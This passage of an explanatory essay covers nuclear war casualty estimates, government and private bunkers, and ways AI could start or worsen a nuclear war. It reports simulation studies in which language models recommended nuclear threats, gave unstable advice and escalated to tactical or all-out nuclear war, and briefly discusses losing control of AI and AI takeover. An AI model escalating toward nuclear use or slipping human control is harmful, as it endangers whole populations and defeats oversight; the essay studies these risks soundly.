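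The estimates differ so much because analysts assumed different conditions for the attack. A bomb that explodes on the ground produces far more fallout than one that explodes in the air, and wind determines where the fallout lands. Analysts usually assumed people would be at home, where the census had counted them, but on a working day many would be in offices and factories nearer the targets. Analysts also had to guess how many people would take shelter. According to Atomic Archive's *The Effects of Nuclear War*, a 1977 Defense Department study estimated 155 to 165 million deaths, assuming no civil defense and only ground explosions. That estimate is close to the top of the range and more than double the bottom.

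The gap between 70 and 160 million partly reflects different attacks, so it doesn't show how many lives shelters could save. Similarly, OTA found that deaths in the refinery case fell by a third if everyone used the best fallout shelter within two miles of home, but that calculation also switched from air to ground explosions.

These figures cover only the first 30 days. After that, survivors would have to restore production before their stocks ran out, and OTA could not say whether they would succeed. The totals do not apply to a war today, because the arsenals are much smaller and the American population is about 50 percent larger, but the reasons for the uncertainty have not changed.

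### How AI could start a nuclear war

One way AI could set off a nuclear war is by giving a false warning or bad advice. In 1983 a Soviet computer system reported American missiles in flight, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. AI might catch such errors, but it might also make new ones, because nobody has data from a real nuclear attack to train it on. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. But a human can still approve a mistake if an AI system has selected the evidence and drafted the options.

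*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested what eight current large language models would advise in 76 crisis scenarios, varying the country and the wording and asking every question five times. The models recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of answers, and either using or threatening to use them in 8 to 23%, depending on the model. Their inconsistency is more worrying for anyone relying on such advice. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the prompts. On 24%, a model chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others, which an adviser who asked only once would not see.

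AI could also speed up a crisis. If one side's systems can find targets and plan strikes in minutes, the other side may feel that it has to decide just as fast. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, both sides chose simultaneously from options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. The deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed, but the increase is large and in the direction that people worried about faster crises would predict.

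The simulation also included accidents, which sometimes replaced a player's move with a more violent one. The opponent could not tell that the move was unintended. Accidents twice turned an already extreme choice by GPT-5.2 into all-out nuclear war.

A third danger is that AI could expose forces that a country relies on hiding. Submarines and mobile missile launchers deter an attack because an enemy cannot expect to destroy them all at once. AI that combined satellite images, sonar and intercepted signals might find enough of them to change that. Even if it couldn't, a government that believed its missiles were about to become visible might fire first or give commanders permission to fire on their own. In one of Payne's scenarios, which involved this kind of fear but not AI as its cause, Google's Gemini 3 Flash chose all-out war by the fourth turn, the only time any model chose it deliberately.

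Finally, a country might attack a rival's data centers because it feared the rival was about to build AI powerful enough to disarm or dominate it. The rival could retaliate with nuclear weapons, or mistake the attack for the start of a larger one. Leaders have considered preventive war over other weapons, so the idea is not far-fetched, but there is no direct evidence of how they would behave over AI.

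The two studies seem to disagree about how readily models use nuclear weapons. Each of Payne's models used tactical ones in 64 to 86% of its games, and none chose any of the eight options for making concessions. Part of the difference comes from repetition, because the games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a 2% chance on each turn adds up to about 28% over a game. The rest probably comes from the setup, since Payne's models had an opponent and could win or lose, whereas Jensen and colleagues asked for one recommendation at a time. Neither study included a human leader who could reject the advice, and both used models older than the best of late 2026. The studies are good evidence that such systems give unstable advice and can escalate under pressure, but they provide very little evidence of how likely a war is.

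### Minutes or months of warning

Fallout is the same whatever started the war, but the cause affects how much warning people get. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one from a submarine can take much less. If a false alarm started the war, the public might get a few minutes' notice or none. People would not have time to evacuate, but those downwind could still reach a basement before the fallout arrived if someone told them to.

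A long confrontation over hidden forces or a rival's AI would leave time to stock basements and teach people about fallout. The attack itself might still come with little warning, because a government that strikes preventively wants surprise. The preparations most likely to help are therefore those that work without warning, such as knowing which nearby building has a deep basement and keeping two weeks of food and water there.

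### Nuclear winter

The 1979 estimates came a few years before scientists worked out that burning cities might cool the whole planet. In a nuclear winter, smoke from the fires rises into the upper atmosphere, where rain cannot wash it out, and blocks sunlight for years. Crops fail even in countries that were not bombed. In 2022, Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues used combined climate and crop models to estimate that a war between the United States and Russia could starve more than five billion people.

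Researchers disagree about how much smoke would get that high. A group at Los Alamos National Laboratory modeled a smaller war, between India and Pakistan, and found that much less smoke would reach the upper atmosphere than Robock's group had estimated. If the higher estimates are even roughly right, hunger would kill far more people than blast and fallout together.

A shelter stocked for two weeks would do almost nothing to get a family through years without a harvest. An adult needs very roughly 225 kilograms of grain a year, so a family of four would need about 4.5 tonnes for five years. A rich household could store that much, but a country would have to keep farming, with hardier crops and less grain going to animals and fuel.

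Some places could probably keep feeding their people after a nuclear war. Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson compared island countries in 2022 and judged Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, Solomon Islands and Vanuatu the most likely to keep producing enough food. The sea around them would soften the cold, and the southern ones are far from the probable targets, though Australia's military ties with the United States might make it a target. New Zealand normally produces several times as much food as its people eat and exports most of it, so it could lose a large part of its output and still feed everyone. But its tractors and milk tankers run on imported diesel, and the country closed its only oil refinery in 2022.

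## Bunkers for governments

Governments built bunkers partly so that someone would still have the authority to make decisions after a nuclear war. If diesel ran short, for example, somebody would have to decide which tractors and milk tankers got what was left, and other people would have to accept the decision. The United States government was digging several bunkers for itself in the 1950s, while Congress was refusing to pay for public shelters.

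### The American sites

The main sites served different purposes. The military dug Raven Rock, or Site R, into a Pennsylvania mountain between 1951 and 1953 as a backup Pentagon, with operations centers for the armed services. Mount Weather, in the Blue Ridge Mountains of Virginia, was for the president, the cabinet and the justices of the Supreme Court, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress Has Cold-War Era Hidden Bunker*. Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado housed NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missiles and aircraft. Congress had a bunker under the Greenbrier, a luxury hotel in West Virginia. From a bunker in the basement of a Maryland college, eight officials would have censored the media and all communications into and out of the country.

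These places were safer than Washington because they were far from it, but the distance also made them hard to reach. In 1962 planners proposed a command center 3,000 to 4,000 feet underground close to the Pentagon, with room for either 50 or 300 people. It was supposed to survive direct hits from the largest bombs and keep its occupants alive for about 30 days, but the government never built it.

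### Congress under a hotel

The Greenbrier bunker was ready in October 1962, just before the Cuban missile crisis became public. It cost $14 million, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Greenbrier Bunker* (2018). According to HistoryNet, it was for the 535 members of Congress and about 500 staff. Its 18 dormitories each slept 60 people, so the bunker had 1,080 beds and cost about $13,000 per bed. The public fallout shelters that Congress declined to finish would have cost the federal government about $10 per place.

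The museum says the bunker is 720 feet underground, but the Federation of American Scientists says it is 20 feet underground, with concrete walls two feet thick. The smaller figure is much more plausible, since congressional leaders later admitted that the bunker could not withstand a direct hit. It could have protected people from fallout and from an explosion 15 to 30 miles away.

Paul Fritz Bugas, who ran the site from 1970 until newspapers exposed it, described the equipment in PBS's *Interview with Paul Fritz Bugas*. Any one of three diesel generators could power everything, and the tanks held enough fuel for 40 to 45 days. There was an operating room, a 14-bed ward, 75,000 gallons of stored water and a well. The museum adds that the bunker had food for 1,000 people for 60 days and an incinerator for bodies. The fuel would have run out first, but by then the occupants could have gone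 outside for supplies, because in the earlier example of very heavy fallout, the radiation after 45 days would be about a quarter of a roentgen an hour.

To hide the work, the government built the bunker at the same time as a new wing of the hotel. The bunker's largest halls served openly as conference rooms. A contractor who had installed 110 urinals asked the hotel's manager what he was going to exhibit there. After construction, 12 to 15 government employees maintained the bunker while posing as staff of a company called Forsythe Associates, and they spent 15 to 20% of their time servicing the hotel's audio and video equipment. Hardly anyone in Congress except the leaders knew about the bunker.

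Accounts of what would have happened to members' families conflict. Tip O'Neill, a former Speaker of the House, recalled losing interest in the bunker after learning that his wife could not come. Bugas said that later plans did include spouses and children, in a pressurized area next to the bunker with room for 1,400. With 1,400 more people and no extra food, supplies would have lasted about 24 days instead of 60. But if families had been left behind, many members might have stayed with their children, which could have left the House without the majority it normally needs present to vote.

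Getting there would have been harder still. The hotel is five hours from Washington by road or an hour by air, and Bugas said that the staff needed four to eight hours to get the bunker ready, far longer than a missile's half-hour flight. The reporter Ted Gup, who revealed the bunker in the Washington Post in May 1992, argued that it belonged to a time when bombers took hours to cross the Arctic, but the Soviet Union had tested a long-range missile five years before the bunker opened. The bunker could have protected Congress only if members had moved there during a crisis, before any attack, and most of them could not have rehearsed the trip because they did not know the bunker existed.

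Thomas Foley, then Speaker of the House, had asked the Post and the Washington Times not to publish. After publication, the leaders of both parties condemned the stories and said exposure had jeopardized the whole program. Richard Gephardt, the House majority leader, signed that statement, but according to Time's *A Brief History of the Greenbrier Resort*, he also told the press that the bunker was "a relic of the Cold War" and should probably be mothballed. The government gave up the bunker, and the hotel has run tours of it since 1995.

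### Who gives the orders

A bunker keeps officials alive, but people outside also need to know which of them is in charge. The Presidential Succession Act of 1947 puts the Speaker of the House next in line for the presidency after the vice president, followed by the senior majority-party senator who presides over the Senate, and then cabinet members in the order their departments were created. One cabinet member stays away from the State of the Union address while the rest attend. The Los Angeles Times reported that the Greenbrier bunker had links to military commands around the world so that a Speaker who became president there could order a missile launch.

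Officials can also delegate authority in advance. In the 1950s President Eisenhower gave some commanders permission to use nuclear weapons in certain emergencies if they could not reach him. This made it harder for an enemy to prevent retaliation by killing the president, but it also meant that more people could start a nuclear war by mistake. British prime ministers similarly write letters telling submarine commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government.

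Britain also shows why planners came to prefer several small sites. Its main government bunker, in old quarries at Corsham in western England, had room for about 4,000 people. By the late 1960s, planners feared that the Soviet Union would destroy it, so they decided to scatter small groups of ministers and officials around the country instead. If an enemy has an 80% chance of finding and destroying any given site, a single bunker has a 20% chance of surviving, while the chance that at least one of five survives is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. But each group has to be able to govern alone, and the groups need a way to agree on who is in charge if several survive.

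Keeping staff in place solves the problem of short warning. From 1961 to 1990 the US Air Force kept a plane in the air at all times with a general on board who could take over command of the nuclear forces. The Greenbrier bunker, by contrast, had only caretakers on duty.

### September 11, 2001

The 9/11 Commission reconstructed in its 2004 report how the system worked on the morning of the attacks. The Secret Service hurried Vice President Cheney toward the bunker under the White House at about 9:37, when the third plane hit the Pentagon. He reached the bunker's conference room at about 9:58, almost an hour after the second plane had hit the World Trade Center. President Bush flew from Florida to air bases in Louisiana and Nebraska and returned to Washington that evening. Helicopters took congressional leaders to Mount Weather. Defense Secretary Rumsfeld stayed at the burning Pentagon and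 sent his deputy to Raven Rock.

Communications were poor. Bush told the commission that the line to the White House bunker kept cutting off and that for a time he could not reach Rumsfeld. The Pentagon tried to bring the Federal Aviation Administration, which controls civilian air traffic, into its emergency conference call. Equipment problems and trouble finding secure phone numbers kept the agency out until 10:17, after the last of the four planes had crashed at 10:03. The official who joined had no responsibility for hijackings.

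The order to shoot down hijacked planes went just as badly. Cheney gave it between about 10:10 and 10:15, after the last of them had crashed. It reached NORAD's regional commanders at 10:31, but they did not pass it on to the pilots they had sent over Washington and New York. At about 10:30, people in the bunker heard that another hijacked plane was five to ten miles away, and Cheney again authorized fighters to shoot down what turned out to be a medical helicopter.

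Transport was also a problem, because the secretary of state was in Peru and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff was over the Atlantic. Most members of Congress left the Capitol with no instructions and nowhere to go. The continuity system protected the top leaders, although none of its bunkers was attacked. It did much less to help them govern during the first two hours, when decisions mattered most.

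The government then began stationing decision-makers at secure sites in advance, which it had never done at the Greenbrier. The Washington Post reported in March 2002 that about 100 senior officials at a time were living and working at secret sites outside Washington. Several congressional leaders said that nobody had told them. In 2005 the House changed its rules so that it could act with fewer members after a catastrophe, and Congress required states to hold special elections within 49 days if more than 100 House seats fell vacant. Federal agencies now have to resume essential work at another site within 12 hours and continue it for as long as 30 days. Starting in 2006, NORAD moved its daily operations from Cheyenne Mountain to a nearby air base and kept the mountain as a backup.

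### FORTRESS

The newest American program, FORTRESS, is for military bases. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced it on September 30, 2026. The name is short for Federal Operations for Resilience, Troop Resources, Energy, Supply and Survivability. Every major base in the country is to generate its own power so that it can keep working if an enemy takes down the civilian grid.

An October 6 implementation memo, obtained by Vincent (2026, *Pentagon memo outlines plan to operationalize new ‘FORTRESS America’ program office*), describes the work in more detail. Besides energy, it covers satellites and radio links, supply chains, emergency stockpiles, and the protection of bases against physical and computer attack. Base protection includes plans for continuing operations and "zero-trust" industrial controls, which check every user and device instead of trusting whatever is already on the network.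 The memo names an interim director and requires eight senior officials to appoint representatives, so the program is at a very early stage.

The standard is 90 days without outside support, three times what civilian agencies plan for. *What is FORTRESS?* (Cook, 2026) reports that bases may get portable nuclear reactors, large batteries and local grids that can disconnect from the civilian one. The cost and timetable are unclear, and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, called some of the goals "extremely ambitious." Ravi Chaudhary, who formerly oversaw energy and bases for the Air Force, expects enemies to attack the least protected targets first, which would be public works rather than military sites. Even a base with its own reactor would depend on soldiers and civilian workers, many of whom live in nearby towns and would have no water or power at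 home after such an attack.

The government demolished the White House bunker in 2025 along with the East Wing, and is building a larger bunker on the site.

### Continuity in an AI catastrophe

After a nuclear war or a long blackout, whether or not AI caused it, somebody has to ration fuel, reopen roads and decide which hospitals get power first. Officials with their own electricity and working radios could help a great deal if people outside could hear them and carry out their orders. Bases with 90 days of power might serve as relief centers, though the Pentagon presents FORTRESS as a way to keep the military working.

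In a pandemic, gathering the government in one bunker could be a mistake, because one infected senator could spread the disease through a 60-bed dormitory. During COVID-19, the House spread out instead. From May 2020, absent members could vote through a colleague in the chamber, and committees met by video. Spreading out works well against a virus, but it makes the government more dependent on networks, so an attacker who combined a pathogen with a cyberattack could do a lot of damage.

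Bunkers help least when an attack corrupts the information leaders receive. On September 11, Cheney ordered fighters to bring down what turned out to be a medical helicopter, even though nobody was trying to deceive him. An AI system that could imitate voices, alter radar data and write convincing intelligence reports might cause many such errors at once. Officials can use codes to verify that an order came from the president, but not that the report that prompted it was true. To check the report, they need sources that do not share the same network, such as a phone call to someone they know who is looking at the sky, or sensors that report over separate lines.

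Shared networks also undo much of the benefit of scattering. The 67% in the earlier example applies when the enemy has to find and destroy each site separately. If all five sites run the same software, one intrusion could disable them together, and the chance that at least one keeps working falls back toward 20%.

The greatest danger is that the people in the bunkers will be the ones who seize power. Continuity plans secretly give a few officials broad authority, and the eight wartime censors would have been very useful to a usurper. Outsiders have had little chance to check the plans. In 2007 the White House refused to show the classified version to Peter DeFazio, a member of the House committee on homeland security. There are good reasons to hide the sites' locations from enemies, but they do not justify keeping Congress and the courts from seeing the rules about who takes charge.

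### Plans for losing control of AI

Governments began to write rules for AI emergencies in 2025, mostly about reporting them. A California law signed that September requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. These include a loss of control that injures or kills someone. If lives are in imminent danger, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, calls on companies to assess risks including loss of control and to report serious incidents. The White House's AI Action Plan of the same month directs federal agencies to add AI to their procedures for responding to cyberattacks.

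Reporting rules are useful, but an agency that has to resume work within 12 hours of a disaster might not learn what caused it for two weeks. None of the three documents settles who could order a data center to shut down, how officials would find copies of a system running in other countries, or how they would talk to each other if the system could read their messages. The documents also don't deal with a gradual loss of control.

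Continuity planners have already worked on some of this for other disasters. They know how to delegate authority before a crisis, keep separate communications and rehearse with the people who would be on duty. But they have mostly assumed that the attacker is outside and that the government can trust its own computers. A plan for an AI emergency would need a way to run essential services with the AI systems switched off, which gets harder as agencies come to rely on them.

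### The case for protecting leaders

The best reason to protect leaders in a nuclear war is that a ceasefire requires people on both sides with the authority to offer it and the means to make their own forces obey. If a first strike kills everyone who could negotiate, commanders with delegated authority may keep firing. Survivors also benefit from one recognized government rather than several generals and governors who all claim to be in charge.

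However, government bunkers protect the people whose decisions may have caused the disaster, while leaving the public exposed. A safe place might also make leaders more willing to risk war. The $14 million spent on the Greenbrier bunker could have saved about 290,000 people in a war if it had gone to public shelters, at the official estimate of $48 per life, or 29,000 if the true cost was ten times higher. It would be unfair to accuse most members of Congress of putting themselves first, since they did not know they had a bunker when the public shelter bill died in the Senate.

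The Greenbrier bunker was poor value even if protecting leaders is justified. Congress would probably not have reached it in time, and presidents and generals, who would have had to arrange a ceasefire, had bunkers elsewhere. Small staffed sites and reliable communications are a much better use of public money. The objection hardly applies to lines of succession, which cost almost nothing and still work if the leaders who started the war are dead.

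## Private bunkers in the technology industry

The public believes that technology executives have many bunkers that nobody has shown to exist. The evidence for the best-known cases ranges from building plans to a remark at a meeting.

### Zuckerberg's shelter in Hawaii

The best-documented private shelter belongs to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and is on the Hawaiian island of Kauai. In December 2023, Wired magazine described it using planning documents that its reporter had obtained through public-records requests, according to a letter asking Kauai County for the same files (Haskins, 2023). The plans included two mansions joined by a tunnel, with a branch leading to about 5,000 square feet of underground space. Fortune (2024) put the cost of the whole compound at more than $270 million.

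Mark Zuckerberg's 5,000-square-foot underground structure has an escape hatch, its own energy and food supplies, and what looks like a blast-resistant door of metal and concrete, according to Smith (2024). Zuckerberg told Bloomberg that it was "just like a little shelter" and "like a basement."

A third account comes from Ron Hubbard, whose Texas company, Atlas Survival Shelters, makes steel bunkers. Hubbard told Baxter, in *Apocalypse now?*, that he had designed Zuckerberg's shelter, that it was about 2,000 square feet and that it cost at most $2 million, not the rumored $53 million. He added that the construction plans labeled it a "storm shelter." Hubbard may have been counting only the reinforced part, or the design may have grown after he worked on it. By any of these accounts, it is a shelter and probably a small part of the project. At $2 million, it would be less than 1% of the compound's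 cost.

There is much less evidence for the more extreme claims. Some construction workers guessed that they were building "a vast underground city," but each crew saw only its own part of the site. Smith also mentions that Bill Gates and Elon Musk are rumored to have underground facilities.

### Thiel's land in New Zealand

Peter Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and the data company Palantir, became a New Zealand citizen in 2011 after spending only 12 days in the country. He owns 193 hectares beside Lake Wānaka on the South Island. Baxter writes that the local council rejected his request to build a "bunker-like shelter" there, and many other articles give much the same account.

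Thiel's company applied to build a luxury lodge for up to 30 guests, with 15 to 30 staff, according to Crux's *Judge slams council's role as luxury Wānaka lodge rejected again*. In 2022 a panel acting for the council refused consent because the 330-meter-long building would be too visible in a protected landscape, the Otago Daily Times reported. The Environment Court turned down a revised design in 2024. The judge's objections included two straight lines of windows, 190 and 35 meters long, which would be unusual in a bunker.

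The original plans included a basement of 1,165 square meters, more than twice the reported size of Zuckerberg's underground space, but a lodge that size would need room for services such as laundry and boilers. Thiel's company did not appeal again. A local opponent said the company had not withdrawn its application either, according to RNZ's *Reports Peter Thiel has abandoned plans for luxury Wānaka lodge 'speculation'* (2024). Thiel may well regard New Zealand as a refuge, but the public record shows only that he has a passport and some land there, and that the court refused to allow the lodge.

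Thiel has since bought a house in Buenos Aires. Osmonbekov (2026), in *The global rich like Peter Thiel are eyeing the exit door*, describes his move as a relocation, as Argentina prepares to offer citizenship to wealthy investors. La Nación's *La mansión de US$12 millones de Peter Thiel en Buenos Aires* (2026) describes his stay as a two-month visit. A mansion in a capital city might protect its owner from taxes or politics at home, but it offers little protection from a global catastrophe.

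### Altman's supplies

Sam Altman, now the chief executive of OpenAI, told The New Yorker in 2016 that he had guns, gold, potassium iodide, antibiotics, batteries, water, Israeli military gas masks and a large piece of land in Big Sur, California, that he could fly to. Harrison Dupré, in *Numerous Billionaires Preparing for End of Society*, presents these as preparations for an AI disaster. But in the 2016 article Altman mentioned a laboratory-made virus first, then an attack by AI and a nuclear war over scarce resources.

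Most of the items help against only one or two of these dangers. Potassium iodide protects only the thyroid, and only from radioactive iodine. Gas masks can filter out germs, but nobody can wear one for weeks. Antibiotics don't work on viruses, though they could treat the infected cuts and pneumonia that kill people when hospitals close. The guns and gold are for a breakdown of public order. The land probably offers more protection than everything else combined, because someone who stays away from other people is unlikely to catch their diseases.

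Altman, the AI developer most often cited as a survivalist, has since played all this down. In 2018 he told Bloomberg that an earlier plan to fly to New Zealand with Thiel had been a joke, and that he did not believe people could escape by hiding in a corner of the Earth. At a Wall Street Journal conference in 2023 he said that he had "structures" but would not call them a bunker. He agreed with the critics that none of it would help if artificial general intelligence (AGI) went wrong. AGI usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

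### The bunker OpenAI never announced

The most quoted remark about AI and bunkers comes from Ilya Sutskever. In 2023, when he was OpenAI's chief scientist, he told a group of researchers, "We’re definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI." The journalist Karen Hao reported this in *Empire of AI*, relying on people who were present. OpenAI and Sutskever did not reply to requests for comment from Hetzner and Ivanova (2025) for *OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker*. There is no sign that OpenAI built a bunker, and Sutskever left the company in 2024.

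In Hao's account, Sutskever wanted the bunker to protect the scientists who built AGI, because governments all over the world would want such a powerful technology. He added that entering it would be optional. People often assume instead that he wanted to hide from the AI. NDTV wrote that the bunker could protect researchers from a "rapture" that AGI would trigger, but that word came from another researcher, who was describing what Sutskever and some others believed.

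The fear is reasonable, since a country that might bomb a rival's data centers to stop it from building AGI might also kill or kidnap the people who know how to build it. A bunker could save them from a missile if they were inside when it arrived. It would be of little use against their own government, which could surround the building, cut off the power and wait, or send someone with a court order. A foreign government might also find it easier to bribe one of the scientists than to attack.

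### How common these refuges are

Nobody knows how many technology billionaires have a refuge. The usual figure comes from Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, who told The New Yorker in 2017 that he would guess "fifty-plus percent" of Silicon Valley billionaires had some form of "apocalypse insurance." He counted any hideaway in the United States or abroad, and compared getting one to the decision to buy a vacation home. *THE BUNKER CLASS* (Stacy, 2026) repeats the figure to support the claim that private bunkers are a documented global industry. The industry does exist, but Hoffman's guess is weak evidence of how many billionaires are its customers.

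Reports about Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, have the same problem. The Korea Daily's *AI developers resigning* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, describes some employees as scouting remote properties for private refuges. Vesti.az's *В Anthropic обсуждали убежище на случай ИИ-катастрофы* (2026), also citing the Journal, says that discussions of a refuge took place in the company's early days and did not lead to a purchase. Read cautiously, these reports suggest that some employees took the idea seriously enough to discuss buying land.

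Bankruptcy filings from 2023 showed that people at foundations linked to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX had discussed buying Nauru, a Pacific island state, and building shelters there for a catastrophe that killed between 50% and 99.99% of humanity. They never tried to buy it. Nauru would have been a poor choice because it imports most of its food and mining has stripped much of the island's soil.

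### What the market sells

Some private shelters are real products with prices, although the companies that sell them have a strong incentive to exaggerate demand. Hubbard's cheapest model is a small, tunnel-like steel shelter for about $20,000. He says even very rich customers seldom spend more than half a million dollars on one bunker. That amount buys eight or nine rooms, including two bedrooms, a kitchen, a decontamination room, and separate rooms for a generator and batteries. The factory delivers the steel structure, contractors bury it and cover it with concrete, and a hatch connects it to the house above.

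Larry Hall, a Kansas developer, bought a disused missile silo for about $300,000 and finished turning it into apartments in 2012, at a cost of nearly $20 million. His Survival Condo has room for about 75 people and, according to Hall, enough food and fuel for five years. A company called Vivos leases hundreds of concrete igloos in South Dakota that the army once used to store ammunition. A lease has cost roughly $35,000 to $55,000 at different times, plus an annual fee, and tenants have to install their own ventilation, power and plumbing.

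To compare prices per place, the table assumes that four people share a steel shelter, eight share a full floor of the silo and ten share an igloo.

| Shelter | Price | Price per place | Claimed stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small steel tunnel | $20,000 | $5,000 | Depends on supplies |
| Large steel bunker | $500,000 | $125,000 | Up to 30 days on filtered air |
| Full floor in the Kansas silo | $3 million | $375,000 | Five years |
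| Igloo in South Dakota | $55,000 | $5,500, before fitting out | Depends on supplies |
| Swiss public shelter (official fee) | 1,400 francs | about $1,750 | Hours to days under current plans |

The large steel bunker costs about 70 times as much per place as the Swiss fee, and much of the extra money pays for comfort. The Swiss concrete shell stops fallout just as well. The Swiss household mainly lacks food, and a year's supply of grain, beans and oil for a family of four costs perhaps two or three thousand dollars. A family with $20,000 to spend could therefore get much of the protection of a half-million-dollar bunker if it could tolerate cramped conditions.

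Buyers who pay for a place in a shared site also risk never getting one. The silo opened and the igloos have tenants, but other projects have failed. Trident Lakes, a Texas resort with hundreds of underground homes that developers announced in 2016, never opened. A plan by Silicon Valley investors to build a floating city off French Polynesia collapsed after local people protested and accused the founders of neo-colonialism. Unlike the buyer of a steel shelter, who can inspect it before it goes into the ground, someone who pays a deposit on an underground resort depends on the developer to find enough other customers to finish it.

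### Getting there

The owner of a private refuge may not be able to reach it in time. Someone who spends two weeks a year at a remote property has about a 4% chance of being there on the day of an attack. The flight from San Francisco to New Zealand takes about 13 hours, far longer than a missile takes to arrive, so a refuge there helps only people who leave early. The owner also needs a pilot, who may not want to leave a spouse and children behind. If authorities ground civilian aircraft, as the United States did on September 11, 2001, the owner cannot use a private jet.

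Border closures can also keep owners from reaching bunkers abroad. In March 2020 New Zealand shut out almost everyone except citizens and residents. Thiel, a New Zealand citizen, could still have entered, but an American who owned a bunker there and had no right to live in the country could not. In a slow catastrophe such as a pandemic, the right to enter the country may matter more than the bunker itself.

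Hubbard says that billionaires usually avoid having to travel to a distant shelter by putting a modest one under each of their homes. Four $500,000 shelters in the places where a family lives will protect it from a sudden attack far more reliably than one $2 million shelter on an island. But the homes are often in or near large cities, where a blast could destroy the shelter and crowds might come to the door.

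### Guards, staff and neighbors

The best-known story about bunker staff comes from the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff. Five wealthy men from technology investing and hedge funds paid him to come to a desert resort and talk about the future. They began with investment questions but soon turned to whether Alaska or New Zealand would be safer. One of them, who ran a brokerage and had nearly finished an underground bunker, asked how to keep authority over his security force after "the Event," their word for whatever brought society down. Money might be worthless by then, so the guards would have no reason to obey.

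The men considered locking up the food with combinations only they knew, making the guards wear disciplinary collars, and replacing the guards with robots. Rushkoff advised them to treat their guards well now. His is the only account of the conversation, he doesn't name the men, and he uses the story to criticize their whole outlook, so it is weak evidence of what rich people in general think. But keeping guards loyal is a real problem even if he doesn't remember the meeting exactly.

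Keeping one guard at the gate at all times takes 168 hours of work a week, or four people working 42 hours each. Two posts need eight guards. If each guard brings a partner and two children, they add 32 people to the refuge. Food stocked to last the owner's family of five for a year would then run out in about seven weeks. If the guards have to leave their families outside, they will probably go home to them.

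Locking up the food would make things worse, since it would give armed guards a reason to force the combination out of the owner. Making the guards wear collars would also give them a reason to turn on the owner. Robots might work as guards in a blackout or an epidemic, though someone would have to repair them, but they might be unreliable in a catastrophe caused by AI.

It is easier to give the guards a stake in the bunker by housing their families there, stocking enough for everyone and agreeing in advance on how to make decisions. The bunker then becomes a small community, with the owner in a role closer to that of a mayor. Rushkoff thinks even this is too narrow, telling Baxter that "successful prepping is a team sport" because starving neighbors will eventually break in. He may be too pessimistic, since research on ordinary disasters has mostly found that neighbors help each other and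 that looting is uncommon. But those disasters end within days or weeks, with outside help, and nobody has good evidence about what guards or neighbors do after a year.

### Fuel, spare parts and secrecy

A diesel generator produces about three kilowatt-hours from a liter of fuel. A household that uses a steady three kilowatts for lights, pumps, filters and a freezer would burn a liter an hour, or nearly 8,800 liters a year. Untreated diesel starts to go bad after about a year, so a bigger tank helps only up to a point. Solar panels need no fuel, but they have to sit outside, where they are exposed to weather or ash and passersby can see them. An owner cut off from the outside world also has to keep a spare for every pump and circuit board and know how to fit it.

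Secrecy tends to fail much earlier, often during construction. Zuckerberg's workers signed nondisclosure agreements, and crews on different parts of the site were forbidden to speak with one another, but Wired found the plans in public records. Hubbard also signed an agreement, but six years later he discussed the shelter with a newspaper to correct the rumors. A famous person should also assume that strangers know the address. Jucan (2026) reported in *Mutarea unui celebru miliardar tech în America de Sud* that dozens of protesters gathered outside Thiel's mansion in Buenos Aires in September 2026.

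Ordinary buyers can keep their refuges more secret. A small company that fits hidden safe rooms told Baxter that some clients deal through middlemen, so the company never learns who they are. Contractors still have to install the door, though, and they will remember where it is.

### What owners fear and what they have built

Bunker owners say they fear nuclear war, a pandemic worse than COVID-19 and an uprising against the rich, and Sutskever fears governments. The owners' shelters would protect against some of these threats much better than others.

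Private bunkers are best suited to protecting people from fallout. About 3.6 inches of packed earth halves gamma radiation, so three feet provides ten halvings and reduces it by a factor of roughly 1,000. In the earlier example of very heavy fallout, that would cut the two-week dose from 3,400 roentgens to about 3.4, if the entrance were also shielded well enough. Thirty days of filtered air easily covers the period when going outside is most dangerous. Few of these bunkers would protect their occupants from a direct hit or years of failed harvests.

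A private shelter also helps in a blackout of days or weeks, although most of the benefit comes from the generator, the well and the stored food, which would work just as well above ground. In a pandemic, a family that isolated itself before any of them caught the disease could probably wait out the first wave, but a remote house with enough food would protect them almost as well. The isolation ends once guards change shifts or someone has to fetch medicine.

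Unrest has become a more pressing worry for people who have grown rich from AI. In Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* (May 2026), several of them propose sharing the gains from AI, partly to head off a revolt. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned billionaires in January that if they did not support a good version of higher taxes, they would get a bad one "designed by a mob." In June, Wilkins's *AI Zillionaires Are Starting to Get Scared* (2026) reported that the investor Mark Cuban and others feared the backlash could become a revolution. By October, Curi reported, executives at leading AI companies were rehearsing for public anger after a large cyberattack.

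A reinforced room will hold off a mob for a night, and probably until the police arrive, but it cannot stop a new government from arresting the owner or taking the company. In a revolution, the police might also be on the other side. Higher taxes and safer products are likely to protect AI executives from that kind of anger better than stronger bunkers. An AI that had taken over would be an even greater threat to someone in a bunker whose location is known.

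### The owners' case

Owners can answer that a shelter doesn't have to work in every disaster to be worth buying. Zuckerberg has a fortune of around $200 billion, so a $2 million shelter takes the same share of his wealth as $2 would for a household worth $200,000. Most people would pay $2 for even a small chance of saving their children in a nuclear war, without feeling they had to show that it would also work against a hostile AI. The purchase is therefore easy to defend, and it would be a little strange for someone that rich, living on an island in the path of hurricanes, to have no shelter.

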